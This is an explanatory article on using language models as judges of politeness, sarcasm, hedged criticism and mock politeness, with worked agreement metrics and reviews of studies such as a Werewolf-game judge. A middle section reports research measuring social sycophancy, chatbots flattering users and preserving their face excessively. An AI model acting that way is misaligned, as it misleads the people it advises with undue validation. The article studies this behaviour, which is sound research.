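# Language models as judges of politeness, sarcasm and hedged criticism

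## What the labels mean and how agreement is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to label or rate a text in place of a human annotator. Labels such as "polite", "sarcastic" and "critical" are pragmatic, meaning that they describe what a speaker does or conveys with a remark in context, beyond its literal meaning. The words alone are often not enough to decide whether such a label applies.

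Suppose a pianist plays a poor recital and asks a friend how it went, and the friend says, "It was interesting." A judge could label the remark polite, because the friend avoided the word "bad", or critical, because a friend who had enjoyed the recital would have said something warmer. If the friend drawled "interesting" and meant the pianist to notice, the label "sarcastic" would also be right.

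Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, collected the remark "It was interesting" by giving people and language models short scenarios in which someone asks for an opinion on a poem, a presentation or some other performance. Each scenario fixed the speaker's true opinion on a scale from 0 to 3 hearts, and this remark came from a scenario with 0. A reader who knows the rating has little doubt that the remark is criticism, but one who sees only the three words must guess.

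### Face and the four politeness strategies

Most of the vocabulary for such cases comes from Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's politeness theory (1987), which builds on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of face, a person's public self-image. Positive face is the wish to be liked and approved of, and negative face is the wish to act without others imposing. Criticism threatens the hearer's positive face, and a request threatens the hearer's negative face. Brown and Levinson sorted the ways of performing such face-threatening acts into four strategies. The examples below are feedback from Zhao and Hawkins's data.

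| Strategy | What the speaker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bald on-record | States the point directly, with nothing to soften it | "It was terrible" |
| Positive politeness | Adds warmth, praise or common ground | "You can even make them better next time!" |
| Negative politeness | Softens the point with a hedge, an apology or deference, so as not to impose | "Maybe try adding some different flavoring ingredients next time?" |
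| Off-record | Leaves the hearer to infer the point, and could deny having made it | "It was interesting" |

A speaker can also keep quiet. Which option people choose depends, in the theory, on the weight of the threat, which Brown and Levinson wrote as a sum:

weight = social distance + power difference + size of the imposition

The greater the threat, the further down the table a speaker tends to go. A professor may tell noisy students outright to be quiet, but only hint at the noise to colleagues. None of the three terms has to appear in the remark itself, so a judge given only the sentence lacks the information that, on this account, shaped the speaker's wording.

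The names of the strategies are easy to misread. Negative politeness is not rudeness, and a bald on-record remark can be friendly ("Your headlights are on!"). Dimitrova-Galaczi, in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, traces part of the dispute among theorists to a confusion between the everyday notion of politeness and the theoretical construct. The same confusion can arise in a prompt. "Is this remark polite?" is a question about the everyday notion, while choosing among the four strategies requires the construct, and good answers to the two may differ.

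*Politeness strategies and the attribution of intentions*, a study of conventional irony in the Mayan language Tzeltal, locates politeness in the intention a speaker conveys rather than in linguistic form itself. This is why speakers can use polite wording to convey an impolite meaning, which is called mock politeness.

### Sarcasm, hedges and hedged criticism

*iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) defines sarcasm as a form of irony in which the literal and intended meanings differ, and the speaker uses that difference to distance themselves from a proposition, often with contempt. "What a triumph", said after the poor recital, would qualify.

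"Sarcasm" also has a narrower meaning. Oprea and Magdy divided their sarcastic tweets into six kinds, taken from earlier work in psychology. Sarcasm in the narrow sense contradicts the facts and criticises an addressee. Irony contradicts the facts without obvious criticism, and understatement plays them down. The other kinds are satire, overstatement and rhetorical questions. Only 324 of the 777 sarcastic tweets in their dataset are sarcasm in the narrow sense. A judge that follows a prompt with the narrow definition would therefore miss more than half of the 777.

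A hedge is a word or phrase, such as "sort of", that makes a statement fuzzier or less fuzzy. Lakoff (1973) studied these expressions in *Hedges* and objected to logicians' habit of treating sentences as simply true or false. Research on politeness mostly uses the term for expressions that soften a statement, such as "perhaps", "maybe" and "I think".

Hedged criticism is a negative evaluation that the speaker softens or leaves implicit. It may contain a hedge, as in "The slow movement was perhaps a little long", or none, as in "It was interesting". A sentence can also contain a hedge without criticizing anything, as in "Perhaps we could meet at four". A program that detects hedged criticism by counting hedges will therefore miss some cases and wrongly flag other sentences.

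Sarcasm and hedged criticism are harder to tell apart, since both leave the hearer to infer an unstated judgment. In typical sarcasm, the words suggest the opposite of that judgment, and the speaker wants the hearer to notice. Hedged criticism weakens or withholds the judgment, and the speaker may be content for the hearer to let it pass. "It was interesting" is usually hedged criticism, though tone of voice, which a transcript doesn't record, can make it sarcastic.

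Annotation schemes divide these categories differently. Zhao and Hawkins's instructions put hedges under negative politeness, and understatement, vagueness and irony under off-record. Yet one of their examples of off-record vagueness is "I kind of disagree", which states the disagreement openly and only softens it. The same sentence would be negative politeness under the rule another research group gave its judge (see below). Zhao and Hawkins allowed up to three strategies per phrase and acknowledged that other researchers would label many cases differently, so a judge can understand a phrase correctly and still lose points for its label.

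### How an LLM judge works

A judge needs a text, instructions, a set of permitted labels and an output format. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) adopt a general description from an earlier survey, in which the model receives one item, a pair or a list, with a criterion and sometimes a reference answer. It returns a score, a ranking or a label, and can add an explanation or suggestions for improvement.

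Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, describe a judge for politeness in detail. They wanted to know how AI agents phrase accusations and requests in Werewolf, a game in which the players try to vote out the werewolves hidden among them. Their judge was OpenAI's GPT Luna 5.6. The prompt contained the utterance, the speaker and the phase of the game. The model first had to name the speech act (an accusation, say) in at most 12 words. It then had to decide how the speaker performed that act:

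- stated directly: bald on-record;
- stated through solidarity or common ground: positive politeness;
- stated but softened through deference or a smaller imposition: negative politeness;
- left for the listener to infer: off-record.

One extra label covered utterances with no dominant strategy, and another covered unusable text. The instructions also warned against labelling by surface markers. An act the speaker has stated is not off-record just because it comes with a hedge, a tag question or an opener such as "Interesting that ...". Li and colleagues ran the judge three times on each item and kept the majority label.

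Zhao and Hawkins instead gave GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the whole scenario, including the hearts that show the speaker's private view and the speaker's goal, and asked them to list every politeness marker in the reply with its strategy. A score of 0 hearts makes the criticism behind "It was interesting" almost explicit. The Werewolf prompt doesn't include the speaker's private view, so a judge using it could label the same remark differently, and both labels could be right given the evidence in each prompt.

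Taking the majority label from three runs of a judge reduces some random error, where the same procedure gives different results on repetition, but it doesn't correct systematic error. Chehbouni and colleagues treat random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity. If a model regularly classes hints as plain statements, it will mostly do so in all three runs, and the majority label will look stable but be wrong.

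### What the labels are for

Chehbouni and colleagues list three uses of LLM judges: evaluating the output of models, improving models by supplying rewards or feedback during training, and constructing data, which includes annotation. Zhao and Hawkins used an LLM judge for annotation, then checked every label by hand and corrected those they thought wrong. Li and colleagues used one to label 1,429 Werewolf utterances and found 88% of them bald on-record, but did not check the labels by hand. Skipping the manual check takes far less work, but it leaves the 88% figure dependent on the judge's accuracy.

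Researchers also use pragmatic labels to measure sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them too readily. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines the social form as excessive preservation of the user's face. Its benchmark, ELEPHANT, scores replies to people who ask for personal advice. A GPT-4o judge gave each reply a yes-or-no label for behaviours such as emotional validation and indirect language, meaning hedges and suggestions where a plain instruction was possible. Averaged over eight models, 87% of the replies used indirect language, compared with 20% of the human answers. The headline result is a count of these labels, so any errors by the judge would directly affect it.

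*Beyond Small Talk (2026)*, a study of how people disclose personal matters to AI systems, keeps the ELEPHANT prompts but replaces the single judge with three. Each judge outputs 1 if a behaviour is present and 0 if it is absent, and the majority decides. All three run at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output least random. *Sweet Talkers (2026)* applies the same notion of face to romantic advice, where deferring to a user's autonomy can leave a plain mistake uncorrected.

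*FIGS (2026)* objects to how the ELEPHANT benchmark defines its validation label, a problem that a more accurate judge would not fix. The label applies to any acknowledgement of the user's feelings, even one that opens a correct and independent reply, so warmth counts towards sycophancy. Replies written to score low on all of the ELEPHANT labels tested did pass as free of sycophancy, but most of them failed a separate test of whether they gave the user an appropriate amount of validation.

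### Where reference labels come from

Researchers evaluate a judge by comparing its output with a reference label, the human label they treat as correct. This label can come from the speaker, outside observers or an expert.

Oprea and Magdy's dataset has labels from the tweets' authors, a trained linguist and crowd workers. Twitter users submitted one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets of their own, explained why the sarcastic one was sarcastic and rewrote it in plain terms. The linguist read each sarcastic tweet with its explanation and rewrite, discarded those with unclear explanations and sorted the rest into six kinds of sarcasm. For the test data, three crowd workers also judged whether each tweet was sarcastic, and their majority vote set the crowd label.

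These labels record different things: what the author meant, which definition the tweet fits, and how it came across. Speakers and observers often disagree about whether something is sarcastic, and neither side is simply mistaken. Oprea and Magdy suggest choosing between the labels based on what they will be used for. Someone mining tweets for opinions needs to know what the author intended, while someone looking for hate speech must also consider how various audiences may take a post.

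Many reference labels mix the sources. Zhao and Hawkins's labels come from experts who knew the speaker's private opinion, which an ordinary observer would not. Cheng and colleagues used three annotators, students and researchers familiar with the project, who discussed their disagreements after a pilot round and then agreed well with one another. The discussion presumably produced some of that agreement, and outsiders might have read the same replies differently. A majority vote also discards the minority's answers, which a soft label would keep because it records the full distribution of answers.

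Developers usually defend a judge by showing that its scores correlate with human ones. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that this helps only if the human scores are themselves valid. Researchers evaluating machine-written text have often defined their criteria vaguely or not at all, and annotators have filled the gap with their own interpretations, so close agreement with their labels is weak evidence that a judge is valid.

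### Accuracy, recall, macro-F1 and kappa

Suppose 100 remarks have reference labels, and 10 of them are sarcastic. The judge finds 2 of the 10 and raises 2 false alarms.

| | Judge: sarcastic | Judge: not sarcastic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: sarcastic | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Reference: not sarcastic | 2 | 88 | 90 |
| Total | 4 | 96 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of items on which judge and reference agree. Here they agree on 2 sarcastic items and 88 non-sarcastic ones out of 100, so accuracy is 90%. A program that labeled every item "not sarcastic" would also reach 90%, without detecting any sarcasm.

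Recall is the share of the truly sarcastic remarks that the judge finds, here 2 of 10, or 20%. Its counterpart, precision, is the share of the judge's "sarcastic" labels that are correct, here 2 of 4, or 50%. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 0.29 for the sarcastic class and 0.95 for the non-sarcastic class. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.62. Each class counts equally however rare it is, so the 10 sarcastic remarks affect the score as much as the 90 others.

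Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. The reference labels call 10% of the remarks sarcastic and the judge 4%. If the two sets of labels had nothing to do with each other, both would be "sarcastic" on 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.4% of the remarks and "not sarcastic" on 0.90 × 0.96 = 86.4%. Chance agreement is the sum, 86.8%. Kappa is the part of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the judge covers:

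kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.900 − 0.868) / (1 − 0.868) ≈ 0.24

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Three judges with the same accuracy on these 100 remarks can differ widely on everything else:

| Sarcastic remarks found | False alarms | Accuracy | Recall | Macro-F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0 | 90% | 0% | 0.47 | 0.00 |
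| 2 of 10 | 2 | 90% | 20% | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| 8 of 10 | 8 | 90% | 80% | 0.78 | 0.56 |

Sarcasm and off-record criticism are the labels of most interest, but they are rare in most collections of text, so accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model detects them. Recall is also imprecise when there are few examples. With 10 sarcastic remarks, detecting one more raises recall by ten percentage points, and if a model detects 2 of the 10, the exact 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 3% to 56%.

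Kappa depends on how common each label is in the sample, so kappas from samples with different mixes of labels are not directly comparable. Cheng and colleagues tested their judge on samples with equal numbers of items that it had labelled yes and no. Chance agreement is then 50%, whatever the annotators answer, and an accuracy of 83% gives a kappa of 0.66. (They report accuracy above 83% and kappa of at least 0.65 on every measure.) In the example of the 100 remarks, a higher accuracy of 90% gave a kappa of only 0.24.

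Such balancing can inflate recall even more. Suppose a researcher draws 48 remarks that the judge labelled sarcastic and 48 that it did not from a large stock with the same proportions as the 100. Half of the first group (24) and one in twelve of the second (4) are truly sarcastic. Recall in this sample is 24 of 28, or 86%, although the judge catches only 20% of the sarcastic remarks in the full stock. The researcher can correct this by weighting the items back to their true proportions, but a reader has to know how the sample was drawn.

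### Judging compared with producing

It would save much of this work if a model's skill at writing tactful or well-judged replies vouched for its skill at judging them. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, tested the link between the two skills, though not for politeness or sarcasm. Their tasks covered three other phenomena:

- False presuppositions: a question takes something untrue for granted, for instance that a party supports a policy it opposes, and a good answer rejects the assumption.
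- Antipresuppositions: a speaker uses a weaker expression where a stronger one fits, such as "a sun" for "the sun".
- Deductive reasoning: a conclusion does or does not follow from a set of statements.

The study tested 14 models on the last two tasks and three on the first, having each model both judge given answers and produce its own. Many did better as judges. On one set of political questions with false presuppositions, GPT-4o matched the human label for 63% of the answers it judged, but rejected the false assumption in only 38% of its own. On antipresuppositions, Qwen-3-14B scored 98% as a judge and 42% as a producer. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among the strongest models in the study, did better as producers, choosing the right word every time but scoring 86% and 82% as judges.

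Judging an item correctly and producing the right answer for it did not reliably go together, either. On antipresuppositions, GPT-4o produced the right word for 64% of the items it had judged correctly and for all of the items it had judged wrongly. The evidence from deduction is weaker because most models' accuracy as judges was between 41% and 56%, which is about chance. Judging more accurately than they produced is therefore no sign of competence on that task.

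Some of the failures were due to formatting rather than pragmatics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered in the required format on only 5% of the deduction items it had to judge, so its 5% accuracy on that task mostly reflects formatting errors.

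## Criticism phrased indirectly

A judge that labels blunt criticism correctly can still miss criticism that the speaker only implies. In 2026, Li and colleagues checked their Werewolf judge, GPT Luna 5.6, against two sets of human labels. It matched 91% of the labels on 43 utterances from the game (kappa 0.88) and 70% on 135 pieces of feedback that Zhao and Hawkins had collected (kappa 0.59). In the feedback, it found all 31 bald on-record (blunt) remarks but only 1 of the 14 off-record (implied) ones.

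### The 43 game utterances

The 43 utterances came from 13 lines of ordinary game talk. DeepSeek Flash, the model that also played the game, rewrote each line in all four politeness strategies, which gave 52 items. Three blunt rewrites failed an automatic check on meaning, so the raters saw the original lines instead. Two of the study's authors labelled the items without knowing which strategy each rewrite was meant to use. They agreed on 43, and the judge scored 91% on those.

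The score therefore leaves out the nine items that people found hard. In four of them, the rewriter had aimed for an off-record remark, but one researcher read it as on-record. Another four fell between positive and negative politeness. Across all 52 items, the judge agreed with one researcher 42 times and with the other 43 times, and the researchers agreed with each other 43 times. The judge did well to agree with each researcher about as often as they agreed with each other, but a fair score for it is a little over 80%.

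The model had trouble with off-record remarks even where the researchers agreed. It found 6 of the 9 off-record remarks among the 43 utterances, and the 3 it missed were all but one of its errors.

These off-record items are also unusual. An off-record remark should let the hearer work out the point, but both researchers thought the meaning had survived in only 1 of the 13 off-record rewrites (8%), compared with 11 of 13 for positive politeness and 12 of 13 for negative politeness. In one rewrite, the accusation that a player "looks like a wolf protecting the partner who vouched for him" became "I'll leave it to everyone else to decide what that pattern usually means." The 8% is a strict count because it excludes any rewrite in which either researcher saw a loss. One researcher saw losses far more often than the other, and both saw a loss in only 3 of the 52 items.

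A judge may recognise such a line as off-record only because it is vague. To recognise "It was interesting" as criticism, the judge has to infer a definite opinion from a remark that sounds complete, and the rewrites barely test that ability.

In the study's main experiment, Li and colleagues replayed game days 2,890 times to see whether blunter or warmer phrasing by one player changed how the others acted. They found no consistent effect on votes or trust. They excluded off-record speech because its rewrites no longer made the same point, so the result does not extend to hints.

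### Where the 135 pieces of feedback came from

Zhao and Hawkins built their scenarios from 13 situations in an earlier psychology experiment. They combined each situation with the four heart ratings and four goal conditions (be informative, be kind, do both, or no stated goal), which made 208 scenarios. They then asked 156 people in the United States and Britain to type what the speaker would say. Each person answered four scenarios, which together covered every rating and every goal condition once.

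GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B also answered all 208 scenarios, so the full collection holds 624 human replies and 624 model replies. Li and colleagues do not state how they chose their 135 replies from these 1,248.

When the researchers corrected the labels from GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they kept the models' label if it was unclear whether a word counted as a politeness marker. They also found that the models sometimes labeled the same words differently in two replies written for the same rating and goal, and sometimes named strategies that were not on the list.

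Zhao and Hawkins compared sets of labels using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. GPT-4.1's raw labels were 0.073 away from the hand-corrected ones, and Claude's were 0.026 away. Both figures are larger than the difference between the strategies of people and models, which was 0.023 and one of the study's main results. Without the correction, labelling errors could have hidden a difference of that size or produced one.

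Zhao and Hawkins found that people used more warmth and fewer hedges as a performance's rating rose. Models also became warmer, but they kept hedging about performances they were supposed to have liked. Zhao and Hawkins worry that listeners will take such hedged praise for criticism. An LLM judge could make the same mistake, because a hedge is weaker evidence of a low opinion when a model wrote the sentence than when a person did.

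The study also had a multiple-choice task with eight possible answers. When asked to be both honest and kind about a 0-heart performance, people and Llama 3.3 70B both preferred "It wasn't terrible" to "It was bad". Across all scenarios, GPT-4o's choices had a correlation of 0.75 with people's, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's had a correlation of 0.41. When the goal was only to be informative, models sometimes still softened their criticism in cases where people chose "It was bad".

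In free writing, negations like "It wasn't terrible" were rare. Of the 1,248 replies, 527 followed the simple pattern of the multiple-choice answers, and only 35 of those contained a negation. Models often paired a compliment with a suggestion instead. A test of indirect criticism built only from such negations would leave out most of what people and models write.

### Whether the hidden rating explains the misses

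The judge's labels for the 135 remarks were as follows.

| Reference label | Remarks | Judge: bald on-record | Judge: positive | Judge: negative | Judge: off-record | No usable label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bald on-record | 31 | 31 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Positive politeness | 45 | 11 | 32 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Negative politeness | 45 | 10 | 1 | 31 | 1 | 2 |
| Off-record | 14 | 11 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

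Li and colleagues attribute the judge's misses on off-record criticism to the fact that it did not see the ratings, while the annotators did. Their example is the comment "It was interesting" next to a rating of 0.

Another part of Zhao and Hawkins's study lends their explanation some support. They showed a second group of people a scenario with its rating, and had them choose between a reply written for that rating and one written for a different rating. People picked the matching reply about 71% of the time when humans had written both and 76% when a model had, against 50% for guessing. The wording seems to give away only part of the speaker's opinion. (Some of the group may just have picked whichever reply sounded nicer, as the researchers suspect.)

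But Li and colleagues describe most of the 14 as plain evaluations from low-rated scenarios, such as "It was not good," so "It was interesting" is not typical. Readers can recognize "It was not good" as criticism without the rating. The rating shows that the speaker thought even worse of the performance, which makes the remark an understatement, and Zhao and Hawkins count understatement as off-record.

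The judge's instructions used a different rule, under which an act the speaker has stated is not off-record. The judge could therefore follow its instructions and still label "It was not good" bald on-record, even with the rating in its prompt. At least some of the misses probably come from the definitions.

The hidden rating also doesn't explain most of the errors. The judge got 40 of the 135 remarks wrong, and only 13 of those were off-record. If the rating had corrected all 13, accuracy would have risen from 70% to 80%. Most of the other errors were positive or negative politeness that the judge called bald. This also makes its perfect recall for bald remarks less impressive, since it applied that label to 63 remarks and only 31 were bald.

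The result may also depend on definitions. Zhao and Hawkins count "It was absolutely amazing!" as positive politeness because its vocabulary is positive. A judge that first identifies the remark as praise and then classifies how the speaker expressed it could reasonably answer "directly". The comparison also gives each remark a single label, although the original scheme allowed several. "Pretty decent for a beginner" appears among the published examples of both positive politeness and off-record speech.

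A fairly small experiment would separate the two causes. Researchers could give the judge the same remarks with and without the rating, using either its own rule for off-record speech or Zhao and Hawkins's definitions, which makes four conditions. Adding the rating alone should raise recall if the cause is missing information, but if the cause is the definitions, it will change little unless the rule changes too.

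People who have not seen the ratings should also label the remarks. If they too call "It was not good" direct criticism, the judge has read the words as other people do, and nobody could have reached the reference label from the words alone. Giving the judge both the rating and the definitions may not be enough, since GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had both and the researchers still had to correct their labels.

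The experiment would need more than 14 off-record remarks. Finding 1 of 14 gives an exact 95% confidence interval for recall of 0.2% to 34%. If the 14 are a fair sample, this is enough to rule out good recall on such remarks, but not to distinguish a judge that finds almost none of them from one that finds a third.

A researcher needs about 100 off-record remarks to estimate a recall near 50% to within ten percentage points either way. Such remarks make up about one in ten of this set, and at that rate the researcher would have to label more than 900 pieces of feedback to find enough.

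### What the misses do to a measured frequency

The 1,429 Werewolf utterances came from a separate set of games, and the judge labelled 3% of them off-record. Li and colleagues advise reading this figure as a lower bound because the judge had missed many off-record remarks in the feedback.

It is tempting to correct the figure by dividing it by the recall. The labelled share depends on two kinds of error:

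labelled share = true share × recall + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate

If there are no false alarms, the true share is the labelled share divided by recall, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the recall value used.

| Recall used | Where it comes from | Implied share of off-record speech |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 1 of 14 in the feedback | 42% |
| 34% | Upper end of the interval for the feedback | 9% |
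| 67% | 6 of 9 in the game rewrites | 4.5% |

At the lower end of the interval, 0.2%, the implied share is well over 100%, which is impossible. A larger sample of feedback would narrow the range, but it would not make the correction valid, because recall on comments about a recital may differ from recall on accusations in a game. The rewrites come from the right game, but a model wrote them specifically to be off-record, and most lost some of the original meaning.

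False alarms make it less certain that 3% is even a lower bound. In the feedback, the judge applied the off-record label to 3 of the 121 remarks that were not off-record (2.5%). At that rate in ordinary play, false alarms alone would produce most of the 3%. The judge made no such error on the 43 game utterances, which makes the lower bound plausible, but only 34 of them could have revealed a false alarm.

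The judge was also less consistent on the rarer labels. Its three runs disagreed on 81 of the 178 utterances whose majority label was not "bald", and on about a tenth of the rest.

It would be better to have people read some of the utterances that the judge labeled bald, where most missed hints should be. If they read 300 at random and found no off-record remarks, they could be 95% confident that less than about 1% of such utterances are off-record. If they found 15, they would add roughly 4% of all speech to the estimate. They could also check what each speaker meant, because every utterance in this game begins as a structured record of its content, such as a recommendation that one player vote against another.

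Comparisons between groups need the same caution. The judge labelled 1% of the werewolves' utterances off-record, compared with 4% to 5% for the other roles, which is surprising because werewolves have the most to hide. The comparison is fair only if the judge misses the same proportion of hints from every role. If werewolves hint more subtly, the judge will miss more of their hints, and they will appear more direct than they are.

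### Hedges that pass for politeness

A judge can also make the opposite mistake and treat softening words as polite however they are used. In *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025), models rated the politeness of short messages from 1 to 5 and explained their ratings. GPT-5-mini then split each explanation into single claims and scored how well these matched criteria that psychologists had vetted.

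Experts who reviewed a set of these scores mostly agreed with GPT-5-mini about explicit cues such as "thank you" and "please", but thought it gave too much credit to hedges and modal verbs such as "I think", "maybe" and "could you", which did not always signal politeness. It also gave full marks to the claim that "we" conveyed solidarity in one message, even though "we" referred to an institution there.

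The experts reviewed only 10 to 20 examples, and the study doesn't report how many hedges were overrated. GPT-5-mini was scoring claims about the messages rather than the messages themselves, so the finding is indirect evidence about politeness labels. In a separate check, trained annotators found it 91% accurate at this scoring step on the politeness task, but it could still consistently misjudge one type of phrase.

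The error matters for criticism because critics often use these phrases. "Maybe you could practise next time" may be a kind suggestion or a cutting remark, and a judge that counts hedges would call it polite in both cases. In the Werewolf prompt, Li and colleagues warned the judge against relying on such markers. The judge then labelled 10 of the 45 remarks with negative politeness as bald, so the warning may have led it to overlook some real softening. Li and colleagues report no run without the warning, which would show whether it had this effect.

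### Criticism of code and of papers

Labels for civility look much easier to get right. In *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness*, Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui (2026) used Llama-3.1-70B to label 176,613 code review comments. Two of the authors labelled a random 100 by hand and settled their disagreements by discussion. The model's civility labels matched theirs on all 100 comments, for a kappa of 1.

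Their description of this check gives no count of uncivil comments among the 100. The model labelled 1.23% of the full dataset uncivil, so a random 100 should contain about one. With none at all, kappa would have no defined value, because chance agreement would already be 100%. With exactly one, kappa is 1 if the judge finds it and 0 if the judge misses it, although the agreement rate differs by only one percentage point. The perfect score may well rest on one or two comments. (The 1.23% is the judge's own count, and the true share would be higher if it overlooks incivility.)

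The study defines a comment as uncivil if it is harsh, sarcastic, passive-aggressive or a personal attack. Most softened criticism is civil by that definition, so a judge can correctly label it civil without noticing that it is criticism.

The same judge also scored each comment's relevance from 1 to 10, and this label may have affected indirect criticism more. Ben Sghaier and colleagues removed the 5,895 comments that scored below 4, including "Need some edit here?", which looks like a request for a change phrased as a question. They accept that such comments can make sense to people who know the context, but removed them because a model could learn little from them. That is reasonable for training data, but anyone using the cleaned dataset to study how programmers criticise one another might find less indirect criticism than the original comments contained.

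Reviewers of academic papers also criticise by asking questions. In *Disparities in Peer Review Tone and the Role of Reviewer Anonymity* (2025), GPT-4o gave each evaluative sentence of a review one of four tone labels: appreciative, constructive-analytical, questioning or critical-evaluative. "Have the authors considered a control group?" is a question that also suggests an improvement and implies a fault. Because each sentence gets only one label, the number of critical sentences depends on how the judge labels questions like this.

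Yang, Thelwall and He (2026), in *Beyond Human-Likeness*, come closer to measuring this kind of criticism. They studied reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference whose review form asks for weaknesses and questions separately. They used an open model, Gemma3-27B, to label each point. One label, "feed-forward", is for questions that guide the authors towards a revision. An example would be a request to compare the method with a simpler one, which also implies that the comparison is missing.

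The researchers compared the labels with a human audit of 150 weaknesses and 150 questions, and tried a second model, Qwen3-32B, on the same points.

| Label | Gemma3-27B: agreement (kappa) | Qwen3-32B: agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness concerns ideas or significance, not details | 78% (0.54) | 86% (0.72) |
| Weakness comes with explicit reasoning | 65% (0.31) | 89% (0.73) |
| Question guides a revision | 74% (0.44) | 93% (0.77) |

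Qwen agreed with the audit better on all three, but the main analysis used Gemma. In that analysis, the share of questions that guided a revision was 5.9 percentage points higher in human reviews than in reviews Gemma wrote. Gemma's labels disagreed with the audit on 26% of questions, so a modest difference in its error rate between human and machine text could explain that gap. The direction of the finding is more secure than its size, because most of the study's main differences kept their direction when Qwen replaced Gemma as the labeller or the writer.

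The audited measures do not measure hedged criticism separately. Yang and colleagues record hedges as "qualifiers", a term from Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, and treat them as a sign of how certain the reviewer is. But a reviewer who writes "This may limit the contribution" could be quite certain and hedging only to be polite.

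## Hostile remarks in polite wording

Polite hedging softens a criticism, whereas mock politeness uses polite wording to insult someone. Saying "Thank you so much for your help" to someone who sat and watched is ruder than saying nothing, but a judge that relies only on the wording will label it polite.

Culpeper (1996) described mock politeness as a face-threatening act performed with obviously insincere politeness. Haugh (2015), in *Im/Politeness Implicatures*, defines it as a polite stance that masks an impolite one the hearer has to infer. Taylor (2015), in *Mock Politeness in English and Italian*, quotes Haugh's definition and widens it to any mismatch between politeness and impoliteness that leads the hearer to infer an impolite meaning. The mismatch can be between the words and the situation, as in the thanks above, or within the remark itself, as in "you're amazing, amazingly dreadful".

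### Sarcasm, softening and deceit

Mock politeness and sarcasm overlap only partly. Taylor searched about 96 million words from a British and an Italian online forum for remarks that users had described as sarcastic. Only 60% of the English remarks and 37% of the Italian ones were mock polite. People also describe some mock politeness in other terms, such as "patronising". Taylor's *Beyond sarcasm* (2015) argues against equating mock politeness with sarcasm.

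Sarcasm can also occur without polite wording. Levant, Kuzai and Morin (2026), in *Beyond mock politeness*, collected questions such as "Are you ignorant, or are you lying?", which are phrased as requests for information but leave the addressee no respectable answer. They classed 121 of 301 questions from online political debates as sarcastic, compared with 37 of 787 from unscripted television talk. A researcher who reserves "sarcasm" for insincere politeness would call many of these plain insults. A judge should leave them out when asked to find mock politeness, but may have to include them when asked to find sarcasm.

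In hedged criticism, the speaker uses politeness to reduce the harm. Taylor gives the example "Sorry to say this about your best friend, but she sounds very selfish". The apology softens a criticism that the speaker states openly, so the hearer doesn't have to infer it. Removing the apology would make the remark harsher, whereas removing the thanking from the ironic thanks would remove the attack.

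Mock politeness differs from deceit because the speaker wants at least one person to notice the insincerity. Someone who praises a colleague's plan while secretly working against it is being deceitful and hopes that nobody will notice.

The term "mock politeness" may cause trouble for a model acting as a judge. Taylor found no use of "mock polite" or "mock politeness" on the British forum. Ordinary speakers seem to rarely use the phrase, so a model asked to apply this label probably has to rely on academic definitions.

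### A congratulation at court

The Chinese television drama *Empresses in the Palace* is full of such remarks. In one scene, an emperor's consort congratulates a newly pregnant rival: "Sister Fucha is truly blessed, with child in just a handful of days." The wording is friendly, but everyone in the hall knows that the Emperor has scarcely visited Fucha. Pregnancy after so few visits would be surprising luck, so the listeners are left to wonder whether the child is his.

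The speaker never raises that question, and if someone accused her of slander she could say she had only wished Fucha well. The Empress understands the remark and cannot smile, while a less astute consort takes it as sincere praise.

Haugh's idea of a mask describes this case better than Culpeper's 1996 wording, because the insincerity is not obvious to everyone present. A judge can't find the insult without information about how often the Emperor visited, or predict the reactions without information about which listeners are quick enough to make the connection.

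### A hundred Chinese dialogues

*The Mask of Civility* (Zhang, Xiang and Liu, February 2026) tested whether models could distinguish between politeness, impoliteness and mock politeness. It used 100 short Chinese dialogues with some context. About 60 came from sources such as television dramas and interviews, and the rest were simulated. With instructions only, the six models scored as follows.

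| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 86% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 86% |
| Kimi-k2-preview | 82% |
| GPT-5.1 | 81% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 78% |
| Qwen-Max | 72% |

An accuracy of 86% on 100 items has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 78% to 92%, so the order of the top four models means little. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese models did better than American ones, but they tested only one American model, and it beat both of Alibaba's Qwen models in this condition.

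Zhang and colleagues' more useful finding is that Kimi often mistook mock politeness for politeness. They put the rate at 8–10% for prompts without definitions. This seems to be a share of all 100 dialogues, because the same breakdown gives 28–31% for impolite remarks correctly identified, which they describe as a stable success. If the three classes were about equal in size, Kimi mistook between a quarter and a third of the mock-polite dialogues for polite ones. These mistakes would also account for about half of its 18 errors. They published the breakdown only for Kimi, so the other five models may have erred differently.

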